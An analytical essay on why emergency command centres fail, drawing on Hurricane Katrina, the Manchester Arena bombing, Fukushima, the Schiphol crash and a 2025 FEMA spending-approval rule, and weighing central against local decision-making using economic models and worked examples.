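Officials from the department blamed the "fog of war". At a U.S. Senate hearing in February 2006, Broderick accepted responsibility for failing to inform senior officials, but said the reports on Monday had conflicted. Some described water up to the rooftops, while others indicated no breaches. Nobody could tell him whether the pumps were keeping up with the water or whether engineers could quickly plug a gap. In his written statement, he added that the centre should not act on first or unconfirmed reports because they almost always turn out to be incomplete.

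Brown testified that officials in Louisiana were still debating on Monday afternoon whether the water had come from a breach or from overtopping. The reports were also less independent than they appear when listed. The Transportation Security Administration was quoting the Weather Service, and the Coast Guard's figure of three to eight feet matched the one in that quotation, so both may have come from a single warning.

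Reports that only repeat an earlier one add no evidence. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that an official starts with a 20 per cent estimate that a levee has broken, and that each report is three times as likely to arrive if it has broken as if it has not. One report raises the estimate to 43 per cent. Three independent reports raise it to 87 per cent, but if two of them repeat the first, it stays at 43. Even at 43 per cent, the centre would have had no grounds to report that the levees had held. The fire department's report was also not a copy of the Weather Service's warning, because it concerned a different canal.

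Officials also wanted confirmation of the reports of a disaster, but accepted television pictures of a party as a sign that the city was safe. Several told investigators that flooding was normal in a hurricane. Confusion on the day cannot explain why the centre's deputy director still didn't know in January 2006, almost five months later, whether the levees had broken on Monday.

The department also defended itself by saying that FEMA had not kept it informed. Brown testified that he reported to the White House and did not call Chertoff because calling would have wasted his time. FEMA staff exchanged e-mails about a failed levee from 8:36 a.m. and about a 20-foot breach at the 17th Street Canal at 10:51, but apparently did not forward them to the operations centre. Broderick recalled telephoning a senior FEMA official on Monday to ask what was going on. The official replied that FEMA would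 send one report in the morning and one in the evening.

Brown testified that requests from above for information were driving his staff "nuts". He said his team once spent the night preparing a briefing for Chertoff, then waited about two hours in the morning for the secretary to become free before Brown sent them back to work.

FEMA's silence only partly caused the information shortage. Lokey testified that Brown had not told him to hold anything back, and the operations centre attributed nine of its spot reports on Monday to FEMA. The centre also had reports of breaches from other agencies before it issued the 5 p.m. report.

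The Senate committee mainly blamed poor planning and analysis, and the evidence supports that view. The centre prepared plans for monitoring events such as the Super Bowl, but Broderick acknowledged it had none for Katrina. He did not know whether anyone was responsible for following local weather offices, although the Weather Service's parent agency had a desk in the room. He and his deputy were unaware that two of the department's own advisers were sending reports from Louisiana. The centre normally sent a team with communications equipment to support the department's senior representative in the field. It sent none with Brown, FEMA's director, because Broderick assumed Brown could draw on his own staff. In New Orleans, however, Brown had few staff besides Bahamonde.

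Broderick's policy was to leave field commanders alone and rely on them to report whatever mattered. That spares busy people constant questions, and Brown's complaint shows why they might appreciate it. But the policy works only if commanders do report important news, and Brown was not reporting it to the department.

Overload probably played a smaller part. The Senate committee's list for the hours before 5 p.m. has only 15 entries, and not all of them reached the centre. Staff did have to pick them out from everything else that arrived, whereas investigators could assemble them afterwards. Robert Stephan, another senior official in the department, told the same hearing that reports in such a centre ranged from nothing unusual to "the sky is falling". But the centre produced three accurate spot reports that evening, which would be hard to explain if it had been unable to cope.

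There is better evidence that the people receiving messages were overloaded. Broderick mentioned having 500 to 600 e-mails on his computer, which would take more than eight hours to read at a minute each. The president's homeland security staff later gave the House committee 16,482 pages, in which almost every document appeared many times. A spot report e-mailed at night could easily go unread in such an inbox, which was a good reason to telephone.

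The causes can't be weighed exactly, but their order of importance is fairly clear. In Washington, missing plans and disbelief did the most damage on Monday, and FEMA's silence made both problems worse. Overload there mainly affected whether people read the later warnings. In Baton Rouge, overload and the loss of contact with the parishes were central problems from the start.

### What the missing documents might change

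The department gave the Senate committee e-mails from the operations centre's senior watch officer, but none from the agency desks. Of the reports the committee knew the centre had received, it had found all but one in sources other than the watch officer's e-mails, so it expected that there were more. If the Weather Service's warnings reached a desk in the centre, the problem was less a shortage of information than a failure to recognize what the centre had. If FEMA's desk received the e-mails about the levees, FEMA withheld less than it seemed to. Either finding would shift more of the blame onto the centre.

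There is even less evidence about what the White House did. Lieberman, Levin and colleagues report in *Additional Views* that it declined to provide the witnesses the committee requested and told other agencies to withhold material about their dealings with it. The six senators could not establish what Hagin and other advisers did with Brown's warnings, or whether anyone passed them to the president. Brown says he told Hagin about the 17th Street breach by 6 p.m. on Monday, but the White House kept the documents that might have shown whether he did.

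### Would earlier confirmation have helped?

Rapuano told House investigators that confirming the breach would have changed nothing, because nobody could have repaired the levees overnight and search and rescue teams were already working at full strength. The House committee replied that a breach meant the water would keep rising and more people would have to leave, so confirming it could have led officials to start the evacuation sooner. It found that federal officials first decided to obtain buses on Tuesday, when FEMA's Phil Parr saw water reaching the Superdome and realized that the building would be surrounded.

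Much of the later delay had little to do with missing information. Senator Joseph Lieberman told the hearing that FEMA did not ask the Department of Transportation for buses until 1:47 a.m. on Wednesday, about 20 hours after the situation report that confirmed the flooding. The buses began to arrive late on Wednesday, and most came on Thursday. Brown said he had asked for 500 buses on Monday and could not explain what had happened to the request.

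Broderick realized how serious the situation was when he arrived at about 6 a.m. on Tuesday, but he wanted a clearer picture before calling in the group of senior officials meant to plan the national response. Stephan, who led the group, testified that he did not hear of confirmed, irreparable breaches until about 11:30 a.m. The group formally began work at about 2 p.m.

Decisions from above also disrupted work under way. Parr and the Louisiana National Guard spent Tuesday night planning to evacuate the Superdome by helicopter, which they estimated would take 30 hours. Early on Wednesday the state's Guard commander told them to stop, because an active-duty general was taking over. Parr believed this delayed the evacuation by 24 hours.

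The government could also have acted without waiting for confirmation. The national response plan's annex for catastrophes assumed that a credible picture of the situation might take 24 to 48 hours or longer to emerge, and allowed agencies to send help before anyone asked for it. Chertoff never invoked it. The department argued that the annex was meant for disasters with little or no warning, and that it had already sent supplies to the region. The House committee replied that the annex's wording did not limit it to such disasters, and that the supplies were clearly not enough for a catastrophe like Katrina.

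Some officials acted on their own initiative. Craig Fugate, Florida's emergency director, shipped water and ice to Mississippi without being sure he had a formal request. He told Bill Carwile, FEMA's coordinator there, that he would continue until someone told him to stop. Carwile told Fugate he was doing the right thing and promised to deal with the paperwork later.

The number of people who died because of the delay is unknown, and Lieberman and colleagues concluded that nobody would ever know how many deaths better leadership could have prevented. A correct situation report at 5 p.m. on Monday would have come too late for anyone who had drowned that morning. It might have helped people who died while waiting for rescue or evacuation over the next three days, but only if officials had acted on it faster than they acted on the correct report they received on Tuesday. To estimate how many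 deaths the delay caused, a researcher would need to know when and where each person died, and what help could have reached them by then.

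## Have other crisis centres failed in the same ways?

Several things went wrong in Washington at once during Hurricane Katrina, so it is hard to tell how much damage each would have done alone. Four other cases come closer to isolating a single problem. At Manchester Arena in 2017, a single police officer had too much to do. During the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, Japan's prime minister lacked facts and began to intervene in the running of the plant. After a plane crash near Amsterdam in 2009, command centres heard very little for hours while the rescue went ahead without them. In 2025, a spending rule required a cabinet secretary to approve routine purchases by the American disaster agency.

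### Manchester Arena: one officer with four commands

On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people in the City Room, a foyer outside Manchester Arena, as families were leaving a concert. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), a public inquiry led by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, reconstructed the emergency response almost minute by minute.

Greater Manchester Police relied on its force duty officer, an inspector in the control room, to run the first stage of a large emergency. Dale Sexton, the duty officer that night, heard about the attack at 22:34 and immediately became tactical and strategic commander of the police response. At 22:40 he also took on tactical and strategic command of the armed officers, so within six minutes he held four command roles.

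| Time | Event | Minutes since the first emergency call |
|---|---|---|
| 22:31 | The police receive the first call | 0 |
| 22:39 | British Transport Police, who patrol the adjoining station, declare a major incident | 8 |
| 22:43 | Armed officers make a quick check of the City Room | 12 |
| 22:47 | Sexton declares Operation Plato, the national plan for a marauding armed terrorist | 16 |
| 22:53 | The first ambulance service paramedic enters the City Room | 22 |
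| 23:15 | Two more paramedics enter | 44 |
| 23:39 | The last living casualty leaves the City Room | 68 |
| 00:15 | A fire service liaison officer learns of Operation Plato | 104 |
| 00:18 | The ambulance service's tactical commander learns of it | 107 |
| 00:36 | The first fire engine arrives | 125 |
| 00:57 | Greater Manchester Police declare a major incident | 146 |

Within minutes, armed officers had established that there was no gunman in the City Room, and they then guarded its entrances. But Sexton did not tell the ambulance and fire services that he had declared Operation Plato. He also did not declare a major incident, which Saunders called a significant mistake that other commanders in the force then compounded, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’* (2022).

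Sexton said he deliberately did not tell emergency crews about Operation Plato. According to ITV News' *Arena Inquiry hears police officer did not tell emergency crews terror response* (2021), the declaration would have made the area a "hot zone", so rescuers would have had to leave and the injured would have gone untreated while police dealt with any gunman. The Independent reported that Saunders instead concluded that Sexton had too much to do and overlooked telling the crews.

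If Sexton kept quiet deliberately, the main fault lay in a rule that he thought would lead to deaths, but if he forgot, it lay in a job that was too big for one person. His failure to declare a major incident favours Saunders's reading that he forgot, because a wish to keep Operation Plato secret doesn't explain it. British Transport Police had already declared a major incident and told the ambulance service.

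Under overload, Sexton dealt with the armed response, which seemed most urgent, and the job of telling other people was left undone. Miller called this omission. It is harder to notice than a backlog because no messages pile up for anyone to see. At 00:15, in the same minute that one fire officer at police headquarters learned of Operation Plato, another asked the fire service's control room whether the police had declared it and was told they had not.

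Christopher Hill, who took over as the police tactical commander at midnight, finally passed on the news. He told the fire service within 15 minutes and the ambulance service three minutes later. That he found the gap so quickly supports one of the inquiry's main criticisms, that more senior officers could have checked what Sexton had done when they took up their own posts. Nearly all the senior commanders who gave evidence said that it was not their job to check on subordinates. The force's strategic commander heard of the attack at 22:52 and reached headquarters at 23:15, an hour before the fire service found out.

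Other services also struggled to reach Sexton. Ben Dawson, who was in charge of the British Transport Police control room, could not speak to him. This Is Lancashire reported that Dawson's staff had no direct line to Greater Manchester Police or to the local ambulance and fire services, so they had to dial 999 and wait in the same queue as the public. The control rooms were not using a shared radio channel, which Police Professional's *Inquiry criticises failures of emergency services on night of Manchester bombing* lists among the inquiry's 12 key failures. When police operators tried a proposed channel at 23:58, 19 minutes after the last living casualty had left the City Room, the fire control room answered at once.

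#### What the overload cost

In the first 44 minutes only one ambulance service paramedic entered the City Room, and only three did during the whole rescue. Police officers, arena staff and members of the public carried people out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables. Firefighters have stretchers and are trained to use them, but their engines had gathered at a fire station away from the arena. The first engine reached the scene almost an hour after the last living casualty had left the City Room.

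Saunders found that John Atkinson, one of those who died, would probably have survived with a better response. Rescuers carried him out of the City Room at 23:17, and he reached hospital 49 minutes later. Saunders saw only a remote possibility that Saffie-Rose Roussos could have survived, and no possibility for the other 20 victims.

Sexton's overload does not explain all of this. The ambulance service had its own report from inside the City Room by 22:54, and itself decided not to send more paramedics in. A fire service liaison officer sent the engines to the distant station at 22:40, seven minutes before Operation Plato was declared.

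There was also a shortage of information, although people nearby had the missing facts. Inspector Michael Smith, who commanded the police in the City Room, thought it was safe enough for rescuers without special protection. So did the armed officers and the paramedic, but nobody asked them. Andrea Bradbury, a counter-terrorism officer who had retired two months earlier, was wounded in the blast and was sure it was a single explosion with no gunman. She rang the on-call counter-terrorism officer in neighbouring Lancashire three times, and later went to police headquarters to explain in person.

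Even if Sexton had remembered to tell the other services, that alone might not have brought more help into the room, because the announcement could have kept paramedics out under the rules as he understood them. The inquiry wanted commanders from all three services to meet at the scene and judge the risk together, so that the people who needed Smith's view would have heard it.

#### The warnings

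The force had good reason to know that the duty officer's post was a weak point. About a year before the bombing, the duty officer became overwhelmed in an exercise called Winchester Accord. The exercise was testing whether the job could be done from headquarters instead of the control room, so planners could attribute the problem to the location. Ng (2021) reported in *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* that, six months before the attack, the police inspectorate told an assistant chief constable of several concerns about the force's plans. The inquiry heard that the force relied too heavily on the duty officer.

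By 2017 Greater Manchester Police was well aware that an attack like the Manchester Arena bombing could overwhelm the duty officer, but it had not taken adequate steps to prevent that, according to findings quoted in Police Professional's *Chief constable apologises ‘unreservedly’ for ‘inadequate’ response to Manchester Arena bombing*. The force accepted that it had failed to act on exercises that could have reduced the burden.

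The force was also slow to find the mistake. During Lord Kerslake's earlier review of the response, the chief constable told him the force could show that Sexton had informed the other services. The Manchester Arena Inquiry accepted that the chief constable was repeating what others had told him, but could not easily explain how an error on so important a point had arisen.

### Fukushima: a prime minister short of facts

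On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant on Japan's east coast and knocked out nearly all its electricity. Three reactors melted down over the following days.

Japan had planned to manage nuclear emergencies from near the plant. After a fatal accident at a nuclear fuel plant in 1999, the government built "off-site centres", where national and local officials would manage the response together with the operator's staff. The one for Fukushima Daiichi was about five kilometres away. The earthquake cut its power and most of its communications, and damaged roads kept many of its staff from getting there. The centre also had no filters to keep out radioactive particles, and on 15 March the people who had reached it left for the city of Fukushima.

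Decisions that belonged at the off-site centre therefore moved to the prime minister's office in Tokyo, which was badly placed to make them. Prime Minister Naoto Kan worked with a few ministers and advisers, some officials from the nuclear regulator and representatives of the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which owned the plant. They often could not answer his questions. TEPCO's headquarters, also in Tokyo, had a live video link to the plant, but the prime minister's office had none. When a hydrogen explosion wrecked the reactor 1 building on the afternoon of 12 March, Kan and his advisers saw it on television more than an hour later.

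The office also lost information inside its own building. Senior ministry officials gathered in a basement crisis centre, where mobile phones did not work, while Kan and his closest advisers made many decisions in other rooms. Within about 21 hours, they widened the evacuation zone from 3 kilometres to 10 and then to 20, so some residents had to move several times.

Kan lacked reliable reports, so he tried to get the facts himself. Early on 12 March he flew to the plant by helicopter to ask why workers had not yet released steam from reactor 1 to lower the pressure. He and his aides also telephoned the plant directly. The visit and the calls took up the time of the plant manager, Masao Yoshida, who was dealing with several failing reactors.

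#### The order to stop the seawater

Yoshida's staff started pumping seawater into reactor 1 at 19:04 that evening because they had run out of fresh water. At the prime minister's office, Kan had asked whether seawater might restart the nuclear chain reaction, and his advisers were still discussing it. TEPCO's representative there, Ichiro Takekuro, rang Yoshida, learned that pumping had begun and told him to stop because the office had not yet approved it. Managers at TEPCO's headquarters agreed with Takekuro.

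Yoshida quietly told the man in charge of the pumps to ignore his next order, then loudly ordered him over the video link to stop pumping. The water kept flowing, and Kan's approval came almost an hour after the work had started. In May, TEPCO announced that pumping had stopped for 55 minutes, but had to correct itself a few days later when Yoshida revealed what he had done.

Kan had only asked a question, but it reached the plant as an instruction to halt. Uncertainty absorption, the loss of doubt as information is passed along, usually happens to reports on their way up, but here it happened to a question on its way down.

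The episode has become a famous argument for trusting the person at the scene, and Yoshida's judgement was sound given what he knew. It is less clear how much his decision helped the reactor. Later analyses indicated that most of the fuel in reactor 1 had already melted by then, and TEPCO concluded in 2013 that some of the water from the fire engines had probably flowed into other pipes.

#### Three investigations

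Three major investigations reported in 2012: an independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament, a government-appointed committee under the engineer Yotaro Hatamura, and a private inquiry organized by the Rebuild Japan Initiative Foundation. All three criticized how the prime minister's office involved itself in the details of work at the plant. The parliamentary commission was especially severe and said the interventions had disrupted the chain of command and taken up time at the plant. It also blamed the regulator and TEPCO's management for failing to do their jobs, which helped lead Kan to intervene.

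The investigations differed most over the night of 14 March. Kan came to believe that TEPCO meant to abandon the plant. Before dawn on 15 March he went to its headquarters, told its executives that they could not withdraw, and set up a joint headquarters there. TEPCO said that it had intended to evacuate only people who were not needed. The parliamentary commission accepted this and rejected the idea that Kan had prevented a full withdrawal. Hatamura's committee had doubts but could not establish that TEPCO had planned to leave altogether. The private inquiry gave Kan credit for insisting that workers stay but criticized his interference elsewhere.

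The disagreement matters for judging central intervention, because the helicopter visit and the joint headquarters both came from the same habit of stepping in. The joint headquarters at least put ministers in the same building as the video link. The government could have had access to the link on the first day if someone there had known about it and sent an official to watch.

### Schiphol: a rescue that outran its command centres

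On 25 February 2009 a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737 crashed in a field just short of a runway at Schiphol, Amsterdam's main airport. Nine people died and 86 were injured. Wolbers and Boersma (2019), in *Key Challenges in Crisis Management*, analysed the response using reports by the Dutch Safety Board and a government inspectorate. They were interviewing one of the field commanders that morning when his pager went off.

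The first difficulty was finding the plane. A dike hid it from the runway, and controllers knew only that it had vanished from the radar. Dispatchers in Haarlem activated the plan for a crash on airport land, which sent every vehicle to an assembly point inside the airport. An ambulance driver on a nearby motorway had seen the wreck and reported it to the dispatch centre in Alkmaar, which did not tell Haarlem. Members of the public also rang Haarlem with the right location, but the call-takers didn't pass it to the dispatchers in the same room. The regional fire service took about half an hour to reach the crash.

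Command centres opened quickly but had little reliable information for several hours, partly because people in the field were making good decisions without reporting them. The first ambulance crew arrived 18 minutes after the crash and began triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need treatment. Some passengers had already walked or been helped to a nearby barn. Two trauma doctors who later came to the barn decided to triage those patients again, because a crash at that speed can cause serious injuries that do not show. Among the people labelled "slightly wounded", they found 17 with serious injuries and two with severe ones, and had all 19 taken to hospital immediately.

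None of the command teams heard about this second triage. They were left with several counts, made at different places and times, and used them for purposes the doctors hadn't intended, such as telling the public how many people were hurt. Reconciling the field lists with those of 13 hospitals took four days.

Hospitals also lacked information. The plan called for dispatchers to warn between seven and 13 of them, but they warned only six at first, and did not immediately call out the three mobile trauma teams. Several hospitals that had heard nothing official prepared anyway, and some cancelled planned operations. Nobody then told them that far fewer badly injured people were coming than they expected.

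The Dutch press nevertheless praised the rescue. The inspectorate said patients were transported quickly because professionals in the field acted "despite of a missing command structure" (Wolbers and Boersma's translation). The command centres' lack of information mainly harmed the work only they could do, such as informing relatives and distributing patients among hospitals.

The rescuers still relied on some central direction. The plan that sent vehicles to the wrong place also brought 64 ambulances without anyone having to request them one at a time. It also put military police at key points around the airport, and the police could guide vehicles to the plane once somebody had found it. The field commander later called that a blessing.

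Wolbers and Boersma argue that rigid command structures suit repetitive, uniform tasks, and that a loose network of organizations copes better when facts are scattered and changing. The crash fits that view only partly. Haarlem and Alkmaar were parts of a network, but they failed to share the one fact everybody needed. Conditions were also favourable, since the crash happened on a weekday morning, at a single site, with plenty of hospitals nearby. If two planes had crashed, somebody would have had to divide the ambulances between the sites, and rescuers at one site could not have judged the needs of the other.

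### The American approval rule: a bottleneck by design

In June 2025 Kristi Noem, then the US homeland security secretary, required her personal approval for any spending above $100,000 in her department. The department includes FEMA, which routinely signs contracts far larger than that. The rule could cause delay even when nobody was confused or cut off, because it added an approval step to work that FEMA already knew how to do.

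The rule's first big test came within weeks, when flash floods struck central Texas on 4 July. By the following Thursday, nearly 120 people were dead and more than 160 were missing, according to Latin Times' *Kristi Noem’s Efforts to Cut Spending Derailed FEMA’s Ability to*. In CNN's *In Texas flood response, FEMA slowed by Noem’s cost controls*, four FEMA officials said the rule had held them up almost from the start. FEMA would normally have moved its regional search-and-rescue crews close to such a disaster straight away, but the approvals delayed them by several days, according to the San Antonio Current's account of the same reporting. Other news reports linked the rule to unstaffed call centres for survivors.

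The department denied that its response had been slow. Its spokeswoman said other parts of the department had sent rescuers at once, and Noem dismissed the reports of delay as false. The two accounts are partly compatible, since Coast Guard crews could have been rescuing people while FEMA's teams waited for a signature. But the accusations come from unnamed officials, the people they accused issued the denial, and no official inquiry with powers like those of Saunders's inquiry has examined the question.

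The delay probably did not cause deaths in Texas. The water rose before dawn on a Friday, and local officials said the following week that nobody had been found alive since that Friday. Crews that arrived several days late could have helped search for the dead and served as a reserve if the flooding had spread.

There is more evidence of delay in recovery work. Democratic members of a Senate committee reported that by September the rule had delayed at least 1,000 FEMA contracts, grants or disaster reimbursements, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DHS boss rescinds restrictive $100,000 approval process* (2026). Raw Story's *New DHS chief dumps Kristi Noem's move that left disaster victims waiting* gives the average processing time in their findings as three weeks, and lists housing inspections, temporary shelter and crisis counselling among the affected services. The findings come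 from Noem's political opponents, although Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, was also a harsh critic.

If 1,000 items arrived evenly over 13 weeks, that was about 77 a week, and with a three-week wait around 230 would have been pending at a time. Reviewing each item for ten minutes would have taken the secretary more than two and a half hours every working day, for one agency in a large department. A secretary who spent less time would have had to rely on staff to do the real checking, and the signature would have added delay but little scrutiny.

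A secretary answers for the department's money, and central approval may catch waste or duplication that individual agencies miss. But the approval limit was very low for an agency whose disasters can cost billions. The hierarchies Galbraith described became overloaded because their work grew more uncertain. Here the work had not changed, but the new rule turned ordinary purchases into exceptions.

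President Trump dismissed Noem in March 2026. Her successor, Markwayne Mullin, rescinded the rule on 1 April. The department told NOTUS that this would streamline contracts and let its agencies carry out their missions (*Markwayne Mullin Ends Kristi Noem’s Spending Sign-Off Policy*). According to Raw Story, the secretary must still review contracts above $25 million, a limit 250 times as high as Noem's.

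About $2.2 billion for recovery and for reducing future damage was awaiting approval on the day the rule ended. The rule was only one cause of the delay. FEMA had lost more than 2,400 employees the year before, its disaster fund was running low, and the department was 46 days into a shutdown because Congress had not agreed its budget. The Philadelphia Inquirer expected ending the rule to bring states little immediate benefit because of the shutdown.

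### Comparing the four cases

| Case | Main failure at the centre | How long it lasted | Who acted without the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manchester Arena, 2017 | Overload of one officer, who left other services uninformed | 88 minutes from the declaration of Operation Plato until the fire service heard | Police in the City Room, arena staff, the public and three paramedics |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Information shortage, followed by interference in plant decisions | About three and a half days, until the joint headquarters opened | The plant manager, who kept the seawater flowing |
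| Schiphol, 2009 | Information shortage | Several hours, and four days for the list of victims | Ambulance crews, trauma doctors and hospitals |
| US approval rule, 2025–26 | Latency caused by compulsory approval | About three weeks per item, under a rule that lasted ten months | Local and state rescuers, and the Coast Guard |

In every case someone acted without waiting for the centre, but some had more freedom to do so than others. The Dutch doctors used their ordinary professional authority. Yoshida had to deceive his superiors, which worked once but would be a poor basis for a safety system. FEMA's staff could not lawfully sign a contract on their own initiative, even when it seemed urgent, so the approval rule left them the least room to make up for delays at the centre.

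The failures also differed in how visible they were at the time. Kan knew he lacked information and reacted strongly, if not always well. FEMA's staff could count the items awaiting approval. In Manchester, commanders didn't know anything was missing, and the omission lasted until somebody new took over.

These cases cannot show how often crisis centres fail, because governments set up inquiries after disasters that went badly and seldom investigate a centre that coped. Suppose, with invented figures, that a country opens its crisis centres 200 times and 20 of the responses go badly wrong. Inquiries into those 20 find that someone at the top was overloaded in 15, but without data on the other 180 they cannot show whether overload made failure more likely. If someone was also overloaded in 135 of the 180 successful responses, the rate is 75 per cent in both groups, and overload made no difference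 to the result. If the figure was only 45, a quarter of the responses with overload failed (15 of 60), compared with less than 4 per cent of the rest (5 of 140).

The Schiphol case is useful partly because it is an exception to this pattern of selection. Investigators examined it because a plane had crashed, and they found that command centres had lacked information during a rescue that most people considered a success. So a centre can lack information for hours without ruining the response, at least when the people on the ground know their jobs and have the authority to do them.

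Exercises could supply some of the missing comparisons, because organizations hold them whether or not anything goes wrong. Greater Manchester Police ran more than 100 relevant exercises in the two years before the bombing. If the force had counted how many overwhelmed the duty officer, and recorded which tasks went undone in those exercises, it would have had a better estimate of the danger than any single inquiry can give.

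## When is a central decision worth its delay, and what relieves the centre?

The rescuers at Schiphol managed with little help from their command centres, but they had a single crash site and plenty of ambulances. Without those advantages, people at the scene face decisions they cannot make well by themselves.

Dividing scarce resources is the clearest example. If five flooded districts each ask for four pumps and the county owns twelve, only someone who has heard all five requests can judge where the pumps would save the most homes.

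One team's solution can also endanger another team. *A Critical Examination of the Assumptions Regarding Centralized Coordination* (Groenendaal, Helsloot and Scholtens, 2013) describes a fatal fire at De Punt in the Netherlands in 2008. Firefighters approached the fire from opposite sides of a building without knowing about each other, which can drive the flames towards one of the teams.

Some patterns appear only when someone combines reports from several places. Suppose each of a county's five districts normally has four cases of a stomach illness a week, and one week each has seven. A district would have seven or more cases by chance about one week in nine, so no local doctor has much reason to worry. But the county's total is 35 instead of the usual 20, and a total that high would occur by chance only about once in 650 weeks.

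An overview can matter just as much at a single site. After a high-speed train hit a bridge at Eschede, Germany, in 1998, the wreckage lay in two areas, and arriving crews all went to the first they saw. One commander had seen both areas from a hill. Communications had failed, so the commander had a fire engine block the main road, which sent later crews round to the second area.

Finally, some powers belong only to the state. A district leader may be right that the airspace should close or that soldiers should fill sandbags, but usually cannot order either. A government can authorize others in advance to use such a power, but only for situations that somebody has foreseen.

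### Weighing coordination against delay

These arguments show why a central decision may be better, but it also has to be worth the wait. A simple rule is to centralize a decision when

G > cD + L.

G is the expected gain from better coordination, c is the harm from each hour of waiting, D is the number of extra hours the central decision takes, and L is the expected harm from losing local knowledge.

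Suppose the director could divide the twelve pumps well enough to save 60 more homes than the districts would by dividing them among themselves. Sending reports up and the decision back down takes two hours, and 10 homes flood in each hour the pumps stand unused. The director has not seen the streets and puts some pumps in the wrong places, so another 15 homes flood. The delay and the misplaced pumps together lose 2 × 10 + 15 = 35 homes, so the central decision still saves 25 more homes than the districts would.

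If the water rises three times as fast, 30 homes flood in each hour of waiting. Deciding centrally then loses 2 × 30 + 15 = 75 homes, more than the 60 it saves, so the districts should divide the pumps themselves. At that speed, a central decision is worth waiting for only if it takes less than an hour and a half.

The example keeps G at 60 in both floods. If the faster flood threatened more homes, dividing the pumps well might save more of them. It might also save fewer, because good coordination doesn't help if the decision comes after its decision window has closed.

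Local decisions can also be slow. Bolton and Farrell (1990), in *Decentralization, Duplication, and Delay*, found that units acting separately may hold each other up, do the same job twice, or both. They concluded that decentralization is desirable when there is little urgency or a lot of private information, but undesirable when the problem is urgent and private information matters less. If the district leaders would argue over the pumps for an hour and a half, the director's two hours add only half an hour. Even in the faster flood, the loss is then 0.5 × 30 + 15 = 30 homes, and the central decision is better again. But the units in Bolton and Farrell's model cannot talk to one another, so it probably overstates the problem for districts with working radios.

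When a decision is easy to reverse, people can avoid much of the delay by acting before the centre decides. The districts could start pumping at once, and the director could move some of the pumps later. Yoshida in effect did this at Fukushima by keeping the seawater flowing while the prime minister's office was deciding. This approach doesn't help with a decision that can't be reversed, such as whether to blow up an embankment.

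### Why reports to the centre lose accuracy

How much local knowledge the centre loses depends partly on how honestly people report to it. *When Does Coordination Require Centralization?* (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2008) examines what happens when each manager cares more about their own division than about the rest of the company.

In their model, a company has two divisions. Each manager knows the local conditions, θ₁ or θ₂, and someone has to choose an action for each division, d₁ and d₂. The first division's profit is

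π₁ = K₁ − (d₁ − θ₁)² − δ(d₁ − d₂)².

K₁ is the highest possible profit. The first squared term is the cost of an action that does not suit local conditions, and the second is the cost of two actions that do not match. δ is the importance of coordination relative to local fit.

The same formula can describe two flooded districts that have to evacuate over one bridge. Each district has its own best departure time, but the police can manage the bridge more easily if both leave together. Under centralization, the district leaders report to a director who chooses both times and wants the best overall result. Under decentralization, the leaders talk to each other and then each chooses their own district's time. Nobody can prove that a report is true, and the director cannot promise to use the reports in a particular way.

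Suppose that δ is 1, and that district A needs to leave two hours earlier than planned while district B, as far as the director knows, can leave on time. The director's best compromise is to have A leave 1.2 hours earlier and B 0.8 hours earlier. If A's leader cares only about A, he or she would like the director to believe A needs three hours instead of two. The director expects such exaggeration and discounts the report.

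In the equilibrium that Alonso and colleagues analyse, the leaders convey only a range of times. The ranges widen as conditions get further from normal, so the director has the least precise information about the districts in the most unusual situations.

When coordination becomes more important, the director compromises more, which gives the leaders more reason to exaggerate. They have less reason to exaggerate to each other, because both want to avoid a mismatch and are more willing to listen. The table applies the model's formulas to leaders who care only about their own districts, and shows how much of the original uncertainty, measured as variance, remains after they report.

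| Importance of coordination (δ) | Left after reports to the director | Left after reports between districts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 4 | 13% | 16% |
| Extremely high | 14% | 14% |

The director's information is at least as good as what the leaders tell each other, but each leader also knows the conditions in their own district without a report. Alonso and colleagues found that centralization does better only when coordination is important and managers are strongly biased toward their own divisions. If managers give their own division less than about 61 per cent of the weight and the other division the rest, local decisions do better however important coordination is.

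When δ is 1 and managers put 60 per cent of the weight on their own division, the average loss from poor fit and poor coordination, calculated from the formulas, is only 0.4 per cent lower under decentralization. When managers care only about their own divisions, the loss is 8 per cent lower under centralization.

This comparison resembles the rule for the pumps, except that it assumes reports and decisions take no time. Adding a delay at the centre would strengthen the case for local decisions. However, the model also assumes that nobody can check a report, whereas a helicopter crew could quickly expose an exaggerated flood. *Organizing to Adapt and Compete*, by the same three economists (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015), also showed that a centralized company can adapt better to local information than a decentralized one, even when its lower-level managers know more and have almost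 no conflicts of interest.

Two laboratory experiments compared centralized and decentralized groups, though neither was about an emergency. In *Communication and behavior in organizations* (Evdokimov and Garfagnini, 2019), people communicated almost as well as they could have, but did not make the best use of what they learned. Decentralized groups adapted to local needs less well than the theory predicts, and centralized groups coordinated less well, although these were their expected strengths. In *Centralization vs. Decentralization*, a game about governing financial networks, all the arrangements did badly when players could not communicate. When they could, groups that shared authority governed well, but groups with a single authority did not.

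### Can anyone coordinate the first hours?

Groenendaal and colleagues doubt that commanders at the top can direct people at the scene in the first hours of a large emergency, or that they often need to. After a railway accident at Ais Gill in England in 1995, emergency service commanders discussed three ways to get casualties to hospital and chose one, but rescuers used all three. After the Oklahoma City bombing the same year, some police officers left their assigned posts to join the rescue.

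The psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues found that experienced fire commanders under pressure seldom compare options. They recognize a familiar kind of problem and do the first thing that comes to mind. Crews will therefore probably obey an order that fits their habits, but they would have done the same without it. They may not follow an order that conflicts with their training, even to save their own lives. In a 1994 wildfire near Storm King Mountain, Colorado, firefighters on a ridge shouted to colleagues below to drop their tools and hurry, but the colleagues held on to them and died.

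Groenendaal and colleagues also question whether emergency services need much coordination. Johan Berlin and Eric Carlström found that police, fire and ambulance crews in Swedish exercises mostly kept to their own tasks, and they saw no evidence that closer collaboration would have helped.

People can also coordinate through marks they leave for one another, a method that biologists who study ants call *stigmergy*. After a fireworks depot exploded in the Dutch city of Enschede in 2000, rescuers agreed to mark the doors of buildings they had searched. Anyone who saw a mark went on to the next building, so nobody had to direct the search.

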